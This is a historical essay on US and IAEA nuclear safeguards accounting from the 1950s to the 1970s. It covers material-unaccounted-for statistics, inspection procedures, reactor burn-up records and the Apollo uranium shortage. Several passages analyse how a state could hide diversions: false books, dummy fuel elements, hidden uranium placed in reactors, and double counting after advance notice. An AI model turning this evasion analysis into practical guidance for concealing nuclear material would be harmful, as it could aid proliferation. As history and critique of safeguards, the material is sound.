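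Burr and Hamada (2014) applied a cumulative-sum test to a sequence of MUFs. The test keeps a running total of deviations, so a series of small ones can trigger an alarm even when none would do so alone.

Jaech pointed out that the limit of error covers only the ordinary scatter of the measurements, while blunders, hidden inventories and unmeasured losses also change the MUF. A well-run plant can therefore exceed its limit without any theft. He proposed estimating this extra variation from a period in the plant's history when its managers had mistakes and unmeasured stock under control, and judging new MUFs against that estimate. However, if someone was already stealing during that period, the thefts become part of what looks normal.

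### What 2 or 3 per cent means as throughput grows

The AEC's February 1965 paper, which appears in the hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, referred to studies of disarmament controls after the failure of the Baruch Plan. According to these studies, an intensive control system could detect diversions almost as small as the measurement errors, which people in the field generally put at 2 or 3 per cent. Such a system would need many staff and much equipment, and a lighter one would be less likely to detect a diversion of that size. The AEC did not claim that its bilateral accounts were this accurate.

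The paper also did not state what quantity the percentage was based on, or how much of the error was systematic. The table applies the percentage to all the material that staff measure. For comparison, the table uses General Accounting Office (GAO) figures of 5 to 10 kilograms of plutonium or 20 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for one explosive device.

| Material | Amount | 2 to 3 per cent | GAO figure for one device |
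|---|---|---|---|
| U-235 that Israel could hold under its 1955 agreement | 6 kg | 0.12 to 0.18 kg | 20 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| U-235 that the Netherlands could buy over ten years | 500 kg | 10 to 15 kg | 20 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| Plutonium that the Yankee reactor could make in a year | 100 kg | 2 to 3 kg | 5 to 10 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium from ten such reactors in a year, at one invented reprocessing plant | 1,000 kg | 20 to 30 kg | 5 to 10 kg of plutonium |

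For the small research agreements, the measurement error hardly mattered. The largest diversion that could have gone undetected would have given a recipient less than 1 per cent of the uranium a device needs, and its enrichment would have been too low for a bomb. The Dutch figure is less worrying than it looks, because most of that uranium was also enriched to 20 per cent or less, and the purchases were spread over ten years.

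Plutonium from power reactors is the difficult case. At a reactor the size of Yankee, an error of 2 to 3 kilograms a year could hide enough plutonium for one device in roughly two to five years. At the hypothetical reprocessing plant, the error could hide enough for two to six devices in a single year. The percentage error is the same in every row, but it amounts to more plutonium at a larger plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Accuracy that was more than adequate for the early agreements was therefore far too coarse for a large reprocessing plant.

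The AEC had a stricter aim in mind for small reactors. According to its 1965 paper, the IAEA's inspection timetable assumed that inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of 200 grams between visits. With an error of 2 or 3 per cent, the uncertainty reaches 200 grams at only 7 to 10 kilograms of material. Measurement alone could meet that aim for a research reactor's stock, where inspectors could also count the fuel elements, but not for a plant that processed hundreds of kilograms of loose material.

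The AEC argued that the statistics left out the contribution of seals and surveillance, and the chance that fear of detection would keep a government from diverting material. It saw the question of how much fear was enough as political, and thought a high chance of detection would probably deter nearly every attempt. A large plant's accounts could not provide a high chance of detecting the diversion of one bomb's worth of material, so seals and inspectors would have had to provide most of the deterrence there.

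### From past experience to a calculated limit

American plants were comparing book and physical inventories long before the AEC set formal limits on the difference. The historical figures that the government published in 1977 went back to 1947. By the time of the Apollo survey, which did its fieldwork in November 1965, MUF was an AEC term with a written definition. The surveyors attributed it to measurement uncertainty, unknown losses and undetected errors, but their definition included no numerical limit.

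The early bilateral reports also seem to have worked without a calculated limit, since in July 1965 the AEC was still judging reported losses against past experience. This had the advantage that past losses include everything that usually goes wrong in a plant, such as spills and dirty pipes. Jaech later tried to put these effects back into the statistics. But the test depended on the judgement of whoever made the comparison, and there was little experience of foreign fabrication plants to compare with.

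The AEC proposed formal limits for private American plants on 1 February 1973 and adopted them on 6 November, in the Federal Register (1973). The rules covered firms that held more than one "effective kilogram" of special nuclear material for work other than running a reactor. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the AEC multiplied the weight by the square of the enrichment. Israel's 30 kilograms at 20 per cent would have counted as 30 × 0.2², or 1.2 effective kilograms. The same amount of U-235 in fuel enriched to 90 per cent would have counted as 5.4, because that fuel is much closer to bomb material.

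The limit of error on a plant's plutonium balance, which the AEC shortened to LEMUF, could be no more than 0.5 per cent, four to six times tighter than the accuracy of 2 or 3 per cent in the 1965 paper. The AEC had first proposed monthly plutonium inventories. Companies replied that they would have to shut down and clean out their plants to meet the limit every month, and might still miss it. The AEC changed the interval to two months so that more material would pass through in each period. The errors of the two inventories stay about the same while the throughput doubles, so they become a smaller percentage of it. The invented plant above, with a limit of error of about 1 per cent of its receipts, would have failed on either timetable.

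The AEC made other concessions. A company that had tried but could not meet the limit could apply for a looser one if it had a programme to improve. The AEC also dropped a set of LEMUF requirements that would have applied from 1976, because it did not think it could predict what the technology would allow two or three years ahead. The limits applied to the whole plant's balance for each type of material, although the plant still had to calculate balances and errors for its separate areas. A plant did not have to shut down for an inventory if it could measure the material in its machinery accurately enough while running.

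The method for calculating limits of error was still unsettled. The journal issue with Jaech's article also reported that the AEC's standards staff had asked an industry committee to write ten standards. The committee took on six, including one for the concept and calculation of limits of error, which went to Jaech's subcommittee on statistics. The AEC's regulatory staff published *Statistical evaluation of material unaccounted for* (1974), a guide to the methods it would accept for deciding whether a MUF was statistically significant.

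By 1978 the Department of Energy had replaced the term MUF with "inventory difference", which the NRC also uses, for the book inventory minus the physical inventory. The new name is less alarming and more accurate, since much of the "unaccounted" material in the department's report turned out to be in pipes or recorded in the wrong column. The two-standard-deviation limit remains in the current regulations (text on FindLaw), which require some licensees to keep twice the standard error of their measurements below a set level. The regulations also require licensees to estimate measurement bias and remove it from the recorded difference when it is significant, which addresses the systematic errors that build up from one period to the next.

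## What could a reactor's operating records show?

Inspectors cannot weigh the core of a running reactor, because the fuel is intensely radioactive and sealed in metal, under water or in a steel vessel. Weighing it would not help much anyway, because the fragments of split U-235 atoms stay in the fuel element. A core that has burned more than a kilogram of U-235 is only about a gram lighter. In a July 1965 paper printed with the hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the AEC acknowledged that inspectors usually could not directly determine how much nuclear material a working core held. Only the analysis at reprocessing showed what remained. Until then, the account depended on calculations of the U-235 consumed and the plutonium formed, and both started from the recorded power.

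### From heat to grams

A reactor's power here means the rate at which it gives off heat. The main power meter displays it, and anyone with the cooling-water readings can calculate it separately. Suppose 200 kilograms of water pass through the core each second and come out 6 degrees warmer. Each kilogram takes up about 4.2 kilojoules per degree, so the core gives off about 5,000 kilojoules a second, or 5 megawatts. If the thermometers misread the rise by 0.2 degrees, the calculated power is off by about 3 per cent.

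Power multiplied by time gives the energy released, in megawatt-days. A reactor that runs for 120 days at 5 megawatts and 160 days at 2.5 megawatts releases 1,000 megawatt-days. Each U-235 atom that splits releases a nearly fixed amount of energy, so about 1.05 grams of U-235 must split to release one megawatt-day. Other U-235 atoms absorb a neutron without splitting and become U-236, which brings the total consumed to roughly 1.25 grams per megawatt-day.

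Israel's main reactor under its agreement was a 5-megawatt research reactor at Nahal Soreq. A reactor of that size would consume about 1.25 kilograms of U-235 in a year with 200 full-power days. A 3 per cent error in the power record, the upper end of the range specialists then expected for nuclear measurements, would correspond to about 37 grams of U-235. By the General Accounting Office's figures, that is less than a five-hundredth of the highly enriched uranium in one explosive device.

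An operator who wanted to keep some U-235 would have a reason to overstate the reactor's power, because the account would then show more uranium burned than the reactor had burned. Overstating the power by 10 per cent would add 125 grams to the amount written off. An operator who wanted plutonium would understate the power, so that staff at the reprocessing plant would expect less plutonium.

If the fuel contains plenty of U-238, misstating the reactor's power in either direction creates a discrepancy at the reprocessing plant. If the operator overstates the power, the plant recovers less plutonium than the records imply, and if the operator understates it, the plant recovers less U-235. Fuel enriched to 90 per cent contains little U-238 and makes almost no plutonium, so overstated power would not show up as a plutonium shortfall.

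Research reactors have small cores, and removing a significant amount of fuel will often stop the reactor from running. Good evidence that a research reactor had run at its stated power therefore also gave the AEC some assurance that fuel was in the core, although an operator with a second supply of fuel could have replaced what he took.

The Yankee power reactor produced 600 megawatts of heat and over 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. The same 3 per cent error there amounts to about 3 kilograms of plutonium a year, some 80 times as much as at the research reactor.

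### The 200-gram aim

The IAEA used the uncertainty in these calculations to decide how often inspectors should visit. In February 1960, experts from seven countries drafted a rule that inspections had to be frequent enough to keep the uncertainty accumulated between visits below a set amount of plutonium or fully enriched uranium (IAEA, *Safeguards Against Diversion*, 1960). The experts left the amount blank because, as a group, they did not think they could settle it on technical grounds. The American, British, French and Indian members thought it could be 0.2 kilograms. The IAEA put that figure in a later draft, and its Board approved the rule in January 1961.

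According to the AEC's 1965 account, the United States, with help from the Pacific Northwest Laboratories, had proposed the agreed scheme. Inspection frequency had been among the most controversial points in the talks because governments treated it as the main measure of how intrusive the system would be.

The final rule, in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), set maximum inspection frequencies. A reactor that used or could produce between 1 and 5 kilograms a year would receive at most one routine inspection. The limit rose by one for each further 5 kilograms, up to six for 25 to 30 kilograms. The IAEA weighted uranium by the square of its enrichment, as the AEC later did for its effective kilograms.

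The weighting meant that a smaller reactor could receive more inspections than a larger one. In the 1960 draft's examples, a 20-megawatt research reactor with 90 per cent fuel got four inspections a year, while a 58-megawatt power reactor with 4.2 per cent fuel got two. The 1961 version raised these to five and four. A 100-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium got six in both versions.

The table's arithmetic is consistent with the rule. Thirty kilograms over six intervals is 5 kilograms per interval, and 200 grams is 4 per cent of that, so the table implies a measurement error of 4 per cent. With an error of 3 per cent, the uncertainty per interval would have been 150 grams, and five visits a year would have been enough.

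The AEC, however, made the rule sound stronger than it was. It told Congress that the timetable was meant to let inspectors detect a diversion of 200 grams between visits, but the IAEA had defined the permitted error as one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 200 grams and the alarm level is the usual two standard deviations, or 400 grams, a diversion of 200 grams sets off the alarm only about 16 per cent of the time. The diversion would have to reach about 730 grams for inspectors to detect it 95 per cent of the time.

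More frequent visits alone also don't reduce a constant error. If a power meter reads 4 per cent low all year at a reactor making 30 kilograms of plutonium, about 200 grams goes unrecorded in each of the six intervals, or 1.2 kilograms over the year. At that rate an operator would need roughly four to eight years to accumulate enough for one device. Inspectors could improve their chances of finding the error by testing the meter, and their visits limited the time someone had to move fuel and put everything back.

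The table stopped at 30 kilograms. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) continued it upwards for larger reactors, and gave inspectors access at all times if the result came to more than twelve inspections a year. Yankee's 100 kilograms would have meant about twenty inspections a year. But Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in April 1965 that the IAEA had made three inspections there since the previous August, two of them without warning the government or the plant's managers. With so few visits, the IAEA must have depended heavily on the seals it had placed on the reactor.

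### Instruments that belong to the operator

The AEC rejected the idea that inspectors could use power readings to estimate how much plutonium to expect at the reprocessing plant, without watching the reactor closely. It did so because the readings did not convert precisely into amounts of plutonium and because the operator controlled the instruments.

The conversion is difficult because the amount of plutonium per megawatt-day varies with the reactor's design and fuel enrichment. It also changes as the fuel ages, since some of the plutonium splits and supplies part of the heat. The IAEA's example of a 100-megawatt reactor, in the band for 25 to 30 kilograms, comes to about 0.7 to 0.8 grams per megawatt-day if the reactor runs all year. Yankee's 100 kilograms comes to a little under 0.5 grams, but Seaborg's figure was "more than 100", so the real gap may have been smaller.

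Physicists can calculate the ratio for a particular reactor only approximately. If their figure for Yankee were uncertain by 5 per cent, the plutonium estimate would be uncertain by 5 kilograms a year even with a perfect power meter. A meter with a 3 per cent error would raise that only to 5.8 kilograms, so better meters would have improved the estimate only slightly.

A separate problem was that the operator controlled the instruments. If he altered only the main meter, its readings might not match the temperature and flow readings, but he controlled those instruments too. The 1961 rules let inspectors test instruments only as far as necessary to see that they worked properly, without reference to their design, so a meter built to mislead might well have passed.

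The rules also required a state to keep its records for at least two years. Fuel can easily take longer than that to be loaded, used, cooled and analyzed, so a state could have discarded the detailed power log before anyone had a laboratory result to compare with it. The IAEA would still have had the state's routine reports, which normally came twice a year.

The AEC thought the operator's instruments had some use, especially if inspectors checked and calibrated them, but only as one more set of figures to compare.

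An instrument that the operator could not manipulate would have been much more useful, and the AEC says people recognised this early. But by 1965, work on such "tamper-proof" instruments had shown that they were not easy to make. The instrument has to stay in the operator's building for months between visits, connected to the operator's pipes and power supply. A locked case protects the meter, but not the water that flows past the sensor. Tamper-proofing also does not help with estimating plutonium production from the meter's readings.

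The AEC saw more promise in devices that record only whether something has happened, such as the removal of a reactor's lid. Like the seals on Yankee, these devices do not have to measure a quantity to within a few per cent.

Researchers later found a way to measure power without the operator's help. Army Technology, a trade publication, described a detector that the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories demonstrated at the San Onofre power station in California. It can track a reactor's heat output over periods from hours to months by detecting antineutrinos, particles produced by radioactive decay in the core that pass through any practical shielding. The problem has lasted longer for research reactors. Decades after the AEC's paper, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) was still recommending new ways to verify their operating history.

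### Uranium that nobody declared

Even an accurate power record does not show where all the neutrons went. Each U-235 atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, and one of them has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. The rest escape or are absorbed by U-238, the water, the structure and the control rods. An operator can place unreported natural uranium where it will absorb some of these neutrons and form plutonium. If the operator pulls the control rods out slightly to compensate, the power stays the same and the log looks normal.

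The AEC described this undeclared irradiation as a diversion of neutrons, to distinguish it from the removal of fuel that a supplier had delivered. The supplier's shipping records do not help detect it, because the uranium may have come from the country's own mines.

How much plutonium an operator could make this way depends on the reactor's power. If hidden uranium captured one neutron for every four atoms that split, it would yield about 0.27 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. The 5-megawatt reactor, at 1,000 megawatt-days a year, would make about 270 grams a year. That is more than the IAEA's 200 grams, and none of it would appear in the accounts, but the operator would need nearly 20 years to collect 5 kilograms. A 100-megawatt reactor running all year could make almost 10 kilograms. According to an IAEA article on research reactors, power level is a determining factor, and the vast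 majority of research reactors under IAEA safeguards ran at 10 megawatts or less.

For reactors that run on natural or slightly enriched uranium, the AEC concluded that the main task was to ensure that everything irradiated in them, whatever its origin, went to a controlled reprocessing plant. Plutonium can't be used in a bomb until someone separates it from the fuel. If all the irradiated material reaches a controlled plant, the plant can measure the plutonium directly, so inspectors don't need to know the reactor's exact output. Knowing the output isn't enough without this control, because an inspector could calculate the plutonium in the declared fuel to the gram and still miss the 10 kilograms in the hidden uranium.

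It is hard to be sure that no irradiated material has gone elsewhere, and the AEC recognised that the difficulty depended on the type of reactor. Some reactors have to shut down and have their heads removed before refuelling. That takes time, and a seal on the head would reveal it. Other reactors have machines that load and unload fuel at full power, so there is no shutdown to watch for. A pool-type research reactor is open at the top, and its staff routinely put samples in the core. They could easily add an extra one, and the main protection is the reactor's low power.

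A government that removed irradiated uranium unnoticed would still need somewhere to process it. The IAEA's 1961 list of considerations for setting inspection frequency began with whether the country had a reprocessing plant. Without one, the government would have to keep the uranium hidden until it built a plant or found another country willing to process it.

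## How did the Atomic Energy Commission check the reports?

In July 1965 the AEC's Division of International Affairs described a typical bilateral inspection for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Staff in the United States compared the recipient's reports with the AEC's own records, and inspectors then went abroad to ask about the differences and look at the material. The division warned that past inspections had varied and that later ones would also differ. Most inspections so far had been at research reactors and the plants that made their fuel.

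The AEC followed the IAEA's 1961 procedures, and later the revised version, "where appropriate" in its bilateral checks, rather than writing separate rules (Downing 1968, *International Inspections in the U. S*). It planned its inspections every six months. How often it visited a facility depended on the type of reactor, the kind and amount of material, and whether the country could reprocess used fuel.

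### At the desk

Before an inspector visited a country, AEC staff reviewed their records of the material and facilities under safeguards there and listed the type and quantity of every American shipment. They then compared the country's material balance reports with these records and noted any differences in the workpapers, the file that the inspector took along.

In an invented example, the AEC has shipped 50 fuel elements, each containing 140 grams of U-235, to a country with one research reactor. The total is 7,000 grams. The country reports that 500 grams have burned, which should leave 6,500, but it reports a stock of only 6,360. The gap of 140 grams is exactly one fresh element, so perhaps the last one arrived after the country had closed its books. A gap of 95 grams would not match a whole element and would more likely come from the burn-up calculation. Staff cannot confirm either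 explanation from the reports alone, but they can tell the inspector what to check.

In this step, the AEC checked only documents. It could check deliveries well, because it had its own figures for what it had sent. It had little information about what happened to the material afterwards besides the recipient's reports and the results of earlier inspections. The 500 grams of burn-up in the example come from the recipient's reactor records, so the AEC could check the subtraction but had no separate measurement of the burn-up.

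The AEC also checked losses at fuel plants mainly through records. If a reported loss was larger than the AEC expected from similar processes, staff noted it in the workpapers with the recipient's explanation, and inspectors discussed it at the plant. Inspectors could check whether the explanation fitted the plant's records and operations, but they could not weigh material already lost down a drain.

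### National books and plant books

About three weeks before a visit, the AEC usually asked the American embassy to notify the host government. If the country kept central records of its nuclear material, the inspectors began there. They compared those records with the AEC's, discussed the differences, and found out whether any material had moved since the last report, in which case they changed their route.

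At each reactor, laboratory or plant, inspectors compared the local records with those of the AEC and the central office. With three sets of figures, they could often tell where a mistake had come from. If the site and the central office agreed with each other but not with the AEC, the cause was probably a shipment in transit or a receipt that someone had measured or entered wrongly. If only the site's figures differed, someone might have made a copying error, or an employee might have taken material and altered the local books.

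All these checks still only compared records with other records. They could expose carelessness or a dishonest employee, but they might not expose a government, which controlled the central records and could also control the plant's. In June 1964, A. A. Wells, who ran the AEC's international division, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the work was like a prudent businessman's check of expensive stock. He said that if the inspectors found something odd, they could do whatever they thought necessary to follow it up.

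### Counting and scanning the fuel

At a reactor, the physical inventory usually began in the cold store, where unused fuel was kept. Inspectors counted the elements and compared the number with the records. If the AEC's shipping documents listed serial numbers, they also checked those against the elements. This connected each element to an entry in the supplier's books, whereas any object of the right shape could have passed a count alone.

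Inspectors then scanned some of the elements with a portable gamma-ray spectrometer, which sorts gamma rays by energy. U-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy as it decays. The inspectors measured the intensity of these rays and compared it with the intensity from a similar object containing a known amount of U-235. This tested the material directly, without relying on the operator's staff or instruments.

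The AEC had developed procedures for measuring U-235 in plate-type fuel elements, single plates, powders and pellets. For scrap metal and cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the instrument showed only that enriched uranium was present, probably because uranium absorbs its own gamma rays. A few millimetres of the metal stop nearly all of them, so a reading from a thick or uneven piece mostly reflects its surface. The AEC told Congress that the results abroad were consistent with its calibrations at American fuel plants but did not give a margin of error.

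The inspectors scanned only selected elements, so their chance of finding a dummy depended on how many they scanned. Suppose the cold store in the example holds 20 of the 50 elements and the inspector scans five at random.

| Dummies among 20 elements | U-235 missing | Chance that five scans include a dummy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 g | 25% |
| 2 | 280 g | 45% |
| 5 | 700 g | 81% |

Replacing two elements with dummies would divert more than the 200 grams that the IAEA's timetable was supposed to make detectable. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the dummies, the inspector would have to scan 16 of the 20 elements. That was practical in a small store, and an inspector who suspected diversion could scan all 20.

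Used elements sat under water in what the AEC called hot storage. Inspectors counted them and compared the number with the facility's records. They also looked for Cerenkov radiation, the blue glow that strongly radioactive objects produce in water. Where possible, they had an element raised towards the surface and watched the radiation there increase. These rough tests of the material indicated that an element had been in a working reactor, but not how much U-235 it still contained. Other strongly radioactive objects also glow, so a determined government might have made a convincing substitute.

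### Indirect signs from the core

Inspectors had to rely on indirect evidence to check the fuel in a working core. They compared the power meter with the cooling-water readings and reviewed the charts on which instruments had recorded the reactor's past operation. These steps tested the operating records on which the burn-up figure was based.

Inspectors could learn something about the fuel itself from the control rods. The operator pulls the rods out a little as the fuel weakens, so inspectors could compare the rod settings with earlier ones. When they had the chance, they also watched the staff exchange fuel elements and noted how far the rods had to move. A fresh element has more U-235 than a used one, so the rods have to go further in when it replaces a used one. If the replacement were a dummy, the rods would have to come out instead. The exchange tested the material, but only in the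 elements that the staff moved.

Inspectors used their own instruments to measure gamma rays around the reactor. They took readings at beam ports, which are openings that let radiation out for experiments, and sometimes at the cooling pipes and the columns that clean the water. The AEC considered these readings useful mainly as independent confirmation that the reactor was running at power. Inspectors could therefore check one claim in the log, at one moment, without relying on the operator's meters.

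Pool-type reactors were much easier to check. The water shields the people above it and the core is usually visible, so an inspector could count the elements and see the glow. In the invented example, he might count 25 elements in the core, 5 in hot storage and 20 in the cold store. The total of 50 would settle the question raised in the desk review by showing that the element missing from the report is in the building.

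Inspectors also checked what the reactor was used for. The AEC's 1964 description of an inspection lists this "facility use check" alongside the records audit and the materials inventory. To find out whether the work had a military purpose, inspectors read the log books, discussed the research programme with the staff, and often took away reports of experiments. A reactor could fail this check even if all its nuclear material was present.

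### Loose material

At laboratories and fuel plants, inspectors counted pieces where they could and weighed the rest. They sampled suitable material and sent the samples to AEC laboratories. They also watched the plant's own laboratory carry out analyses and scanned selected items for U-235.

The weighing tested both the records and the material, because the inspector compared the weight with an entry in the books. Analysing samples in the United States was an even better test, because the recipient's staff played no part in producing the result. Watching the local laboratory at work was a weaker test, but it covered the methods behind nearly every figure in the plant's accounts, which a few samples could not. An inspector who saw a technician skip a step had found a possible cause of many wrong entries.

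None of these steps could expose an overstated loss. If a plant lost 2 kilograms, someone took 1, and the plant reported a loss of 3, the stock would still match the books, however carefully the inspector weighed and sampled it.

### When the fuel came back

The last step took place after the fuel elements had been used and cooled. A plant in the United States, or one under safeguards elsewhere, reprocessed them and analysed their contents. The AEC could then compare the measurements with the burn-up the recipient had reported, which tested both the records and the material and closed the account.

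The isotopes in the used fuel can also show whether missing U-235 has burned in the reactor or been removed. In the example, an element with 140 grams of U-235 at 90 per cent enrichment also contains about 16 grams of U-238. If the reactor uses up 30 grams of the U-235, about 25 grams split and 5 become U-236. Nearly all the U-238 remains, so the enrichment falls to about 84 per cent (110 grams of U-235 in about 131 grams of uranium). If someone removes fuel containing 30 grams of U-235, the enrichment of the rest stays at 90 per cent because the U-238 in that fuel is removed too.

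The drawback was that the final check could come years after a reactor started. Brazil's 5-megawatt reactor at São Paulo started in September 1957. In July 1965 the AEC told Congress that Brazil was arranging to return its fuel elements, and that staff had been stretching out the life of the core while they waited to order new fuel. Any element that had been there since the beginning would get its final check nearly eight years after start-up at the earliest. The analysis would also not measure the plutonium. Myron Kratzer, who had succeeded Wells, said that fuel of 20 per cent enrichment might yield a few grams of plutonium a year in such a reactor, and that the normal process for recovering the uranium would not recover the plutonium.

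### A consistent set of false books

The main objection to this procedure is that a government could keep two sets of books and show inspectors the false one. The AEC raised this objection itself in its February 1965 paper, printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It replied that records are stronger evidence when material crosses a border, and that on-site inspections provide the remaining assurance.

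A government that falsified its books well would avoid obvious contradictions. It would report every American shipment correctly, because it would know that the AEC had the same figures, and would hide any removal of material later in the account. Each step of the audit would then pose a different problem for the government.

| Step | What the government would need |
|---|---|
| Comparison with AEC shipping records | A false entry for something the AEC had not measured, such as burn-up or a loss |
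| Central and facility records | The same false figures in both |
| Count and serial numbers | A dummy with the right shape and number |
| Gamma-ray scan | A dummy that the inspector did not choose, or one with enough U-235 in it |
| Checks in hot storage | A strongly radioactive dummy |
| Checks on the core | A reactor that ran normally without the missing fuel |
| Samples of loose material | Genuine material in the containers, with the theft entered as a loss |
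| Analysis of returned fuel | An explanation for missing elements or for the wrong isotopes |

The AEC's reply is convincing for a country that received finished elements from the United States and later returned them. The AEC held the figures at both ends, so the country's government could falsify only the records in between, and analysis of the returned fuel would eventually test those too. The government could delay discovery for some years but would gain little. The 50 elements in the example together contain less than 8 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while one device needs 20 to 30 kilograms, according to the General Accounting Office's figures.

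Two separate accounts are less useful when the material is loose. If the AEC ships 100 kilograms of U-235 and the recipient's plant measures 99.7, both may have measured honestly, because two measurements of the same cylinder rarely agree exactly. A government could understate each receipt by 0.3 kilograms and keep the difference, but the AEC would see both figures, and a recipient whose figures were always lower would attract attention after a few deliveries. Reporting a false loss inside the plant would be safer for the government, because no one outside the country would have a figure to compare with it.

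The border check also depends on the two countries' records being independent, which they are not if the governments cooperate in the deception. If a country made, used and reprocessed its fuel at home, the material would cross no border after the first delivery, and the country's own books would be nearly all the evidence the AEC had. Uranium that never came under an agreement would not appear in either party's accounts.

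The February 1965 paper divides on-the-spot checks into physical inventories and physical security measures, such as seals, and treats the security measures as potentially very effective. But the July 1965 paper states that the type of inspection it describes did not include security measures. The AEC's example of seals was the IAEA's work at the Yankee reactor. Some bilateral inspections may have used seals, but the typical one consisted of records, counts and measurements, without the security measures that, in the AEC's reply, were meant to cover the time between visits. Tamper-proof instruments might have covered that time, but they were not yet practical.

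The gap mattered because the inspectors gave notice. With three weeks' warning, a government could return borrowed material or, if it had two similar stores, move fuel elements from one to the other so that the inspector counted them twice. One person can carry a fresh fuel element, which is only slightly radioactive. The inspector could detect the double counting by recording serial numbers at both stores, or by sealing the first store until he had finished at the second. In July 1964 the AEC listed nine countries with at least two reactors using 90 per cent enriched uranium, although reactors of different designs could not usually share fuel elements.

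A government would thus have found it hardest to deceive the AEC about small stocks of American-made fuel elements, and easiest about large amounts of loose material that the government processed itself. By 1965 the AEC had little experience with foreign fabrication and reprocessing plants, where the objection is strongest, so it had hardly tested its reply there.

### How many audits, by how many people?

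Wells told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in June 1964 that the AEC had at first sent two inspectors on each visit but now sometimes sent only one, which it thought it could do without undue risk. Sending one inspector saves money, but he has nobody to confirm a count or watch one store while he is in another.

The AEC's list of July 1964 gives some idea of the workload. Of the 36 reactors it lists in the nine countries, the AEC marked four as under Euratom's safeguards and the three in Japan as under the IAEA's. Visiting each of the others once a year would have meant 29 facility visits, not counting fuel plants and countries with a single reactor. Some of the 29 reactors ran at almost no power and may have needed less attention, and an inspector could visit several on one trip.

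Figures in the testimony are easier to find for the IAEA, whose inspectorate was separate from the Commission's. By April 1965 the IAEA had inspected some 20 facilities in about 11 countries, including preliminary visits to see whether a country had a proper record system. It had also made 23 inspections at five American reactors. Its inspectorate had 14 members that July. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA, told Congress in 1964 that most of its inspectors were scientists, although reviewing records was as much a job for accountants. A year later the IAEA had added one man with accounting experience.

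Inspecting loose material took far more people. According to Downing, the IAEA kept a ten-man team at the reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, in August and September 1967 while the plant processed fuel from the Yankee reactor. The AEC had been sending one or two people to a research reactor, and had already concluded in 1965 that the number of safeguards inspectors would have to increase many times over as nuclear power grew.

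The best-documented result of a bilateral inspection is from Indonesia, where the United States had supplied a 250-kilowatt research reactor and about 3 kilograms of U-235. Kratzer told Congress in April 1965 that an inspector had visited in January, had been well received, and had accounted for all the material. Relations between the two governments were so poor that Senator Gore mentioned forecasts of a diplomatic break. The visit is good evidence that the procedure could work in an unfriendly setting, but weaker evidence that it could catch cheating, because the material was a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb and the inspector could count it in finished fuel elements.

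The AEC's report forms should also be read with caution. The typical country report that it gave Congress has lines for "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" results, but a sentence already typed further down states that the physical inspection and records audit indicated satisfactory compliance. The sheet may have been an old report with the names removed, or the AEC may have used the sentence as standard wording. Either way, the useful evidence was in the workpapers and the inspector's detailed narrative, which recorded how he had verified the stock.

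The international division helped negotiate the agreements, and its director approved each country report. An inspector who reported a violation would therefore have been telling his superiors that one of their own agreements had failed. Smyth had told the IAEA's members in 1963 that people might doubt how thoroughly a government had inspected a very close ally, and he gave this as a reason for handing inspections to the IAEA.

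The transfer of inspections to the IAEA limited the AEC's own audit. The AEC would still know what it had shipped, but it would no longer routinely see the inspectors' full findings on what they had counted in the recipient country. In April 1965, Congressman Melvin Price asked whether the United States would receive a complete report of the IAEA's inspections in Israel. Charles Thomas of the State Department answered that this was not the intention, and that the findings would go to the IAEA staff who needed them and, as far as necessary, to its Board of Governors, on which the United States had a seat.

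## What happened when material could not be accounted for?

In July 1965, the AEC told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that recipients explained ordinary losses in their periodic reports but had to report unusual ones immediately, which could lead to a special inspection.

The AEC did not say how large a loss had to be to count as unusual, so the recipient made the first judgement. That works for a fire or a spill, which somebody sees happen, but less well for a shortage that staff find only by counting the stock. Such a shortage may have built up over years from losses that each looked normal. An inspector on a special visit would also have had the same records to read and the same containers to weigh as on a routine one.

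The AEC's account of its inspections does not name any country whose books failed to balance. Most of the foreign facilities it had inspected were research reactors, where inspectors could count the fuel elements, so a large unexplained shortage was unlikely. A dispute over India comes closer to such a case. Under a 1956 contract, the United States supplied India with heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, for peaceful purposes only. India used it in the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC member and a critic of American policy on such cases, writes in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* (2013) that the State Department then gave Congress misleading heavy water accounts, which made it appear that the American supply had played no part. If he is right, the supplier's books were unreliable too,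 because the supplier had a diplomatic reason to avoid a quarrel.

The best-documented shortage of the period was at the Apollo fuel plant in Pennsylvania. A private company ran the plant under American law, and AEC staff surveyed it almost every year, so the case is only indirect evidence about foreign accounts. It is relevant to foreign plants that handled loose material, but much less so to reactors with finished fuel elements.

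### The shortage at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) received its first government uranium in December 1957. In September 1966 Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked the GAO to review how the company had accounted for government uranium. The GAO reported in June 1967, after the AEC had done its own investigation of the company's uranium shortage.

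The shortage came to light through one contract. In September 1962 the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, which worked on a nuclear rocket engine for the government, hired NUMEC to turn highly enriched uranium into material for fuel elements. NUMEC received about 1,013 kilograms of U-235 and delivered about 713 in acceptable product. NUMEC had to recover the other 300 kilograms from scrap and return them within 180 days of finishing the work, or pay for them.

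AEC staff took an inventory in September 1964, while the plant was still running. The books for the Westinghouse contract showed 274.2 kilograms of uranium of all isotopes, but the staff found 185.8, a gap of 88.4 kilograms. They thought NUMEC might soon resolve enough of the discrepancies for an audit to begin. But the company asked for a delay, and its new accountability representative needed time to learn the job. In December the two sides agreed to cancel the survey.

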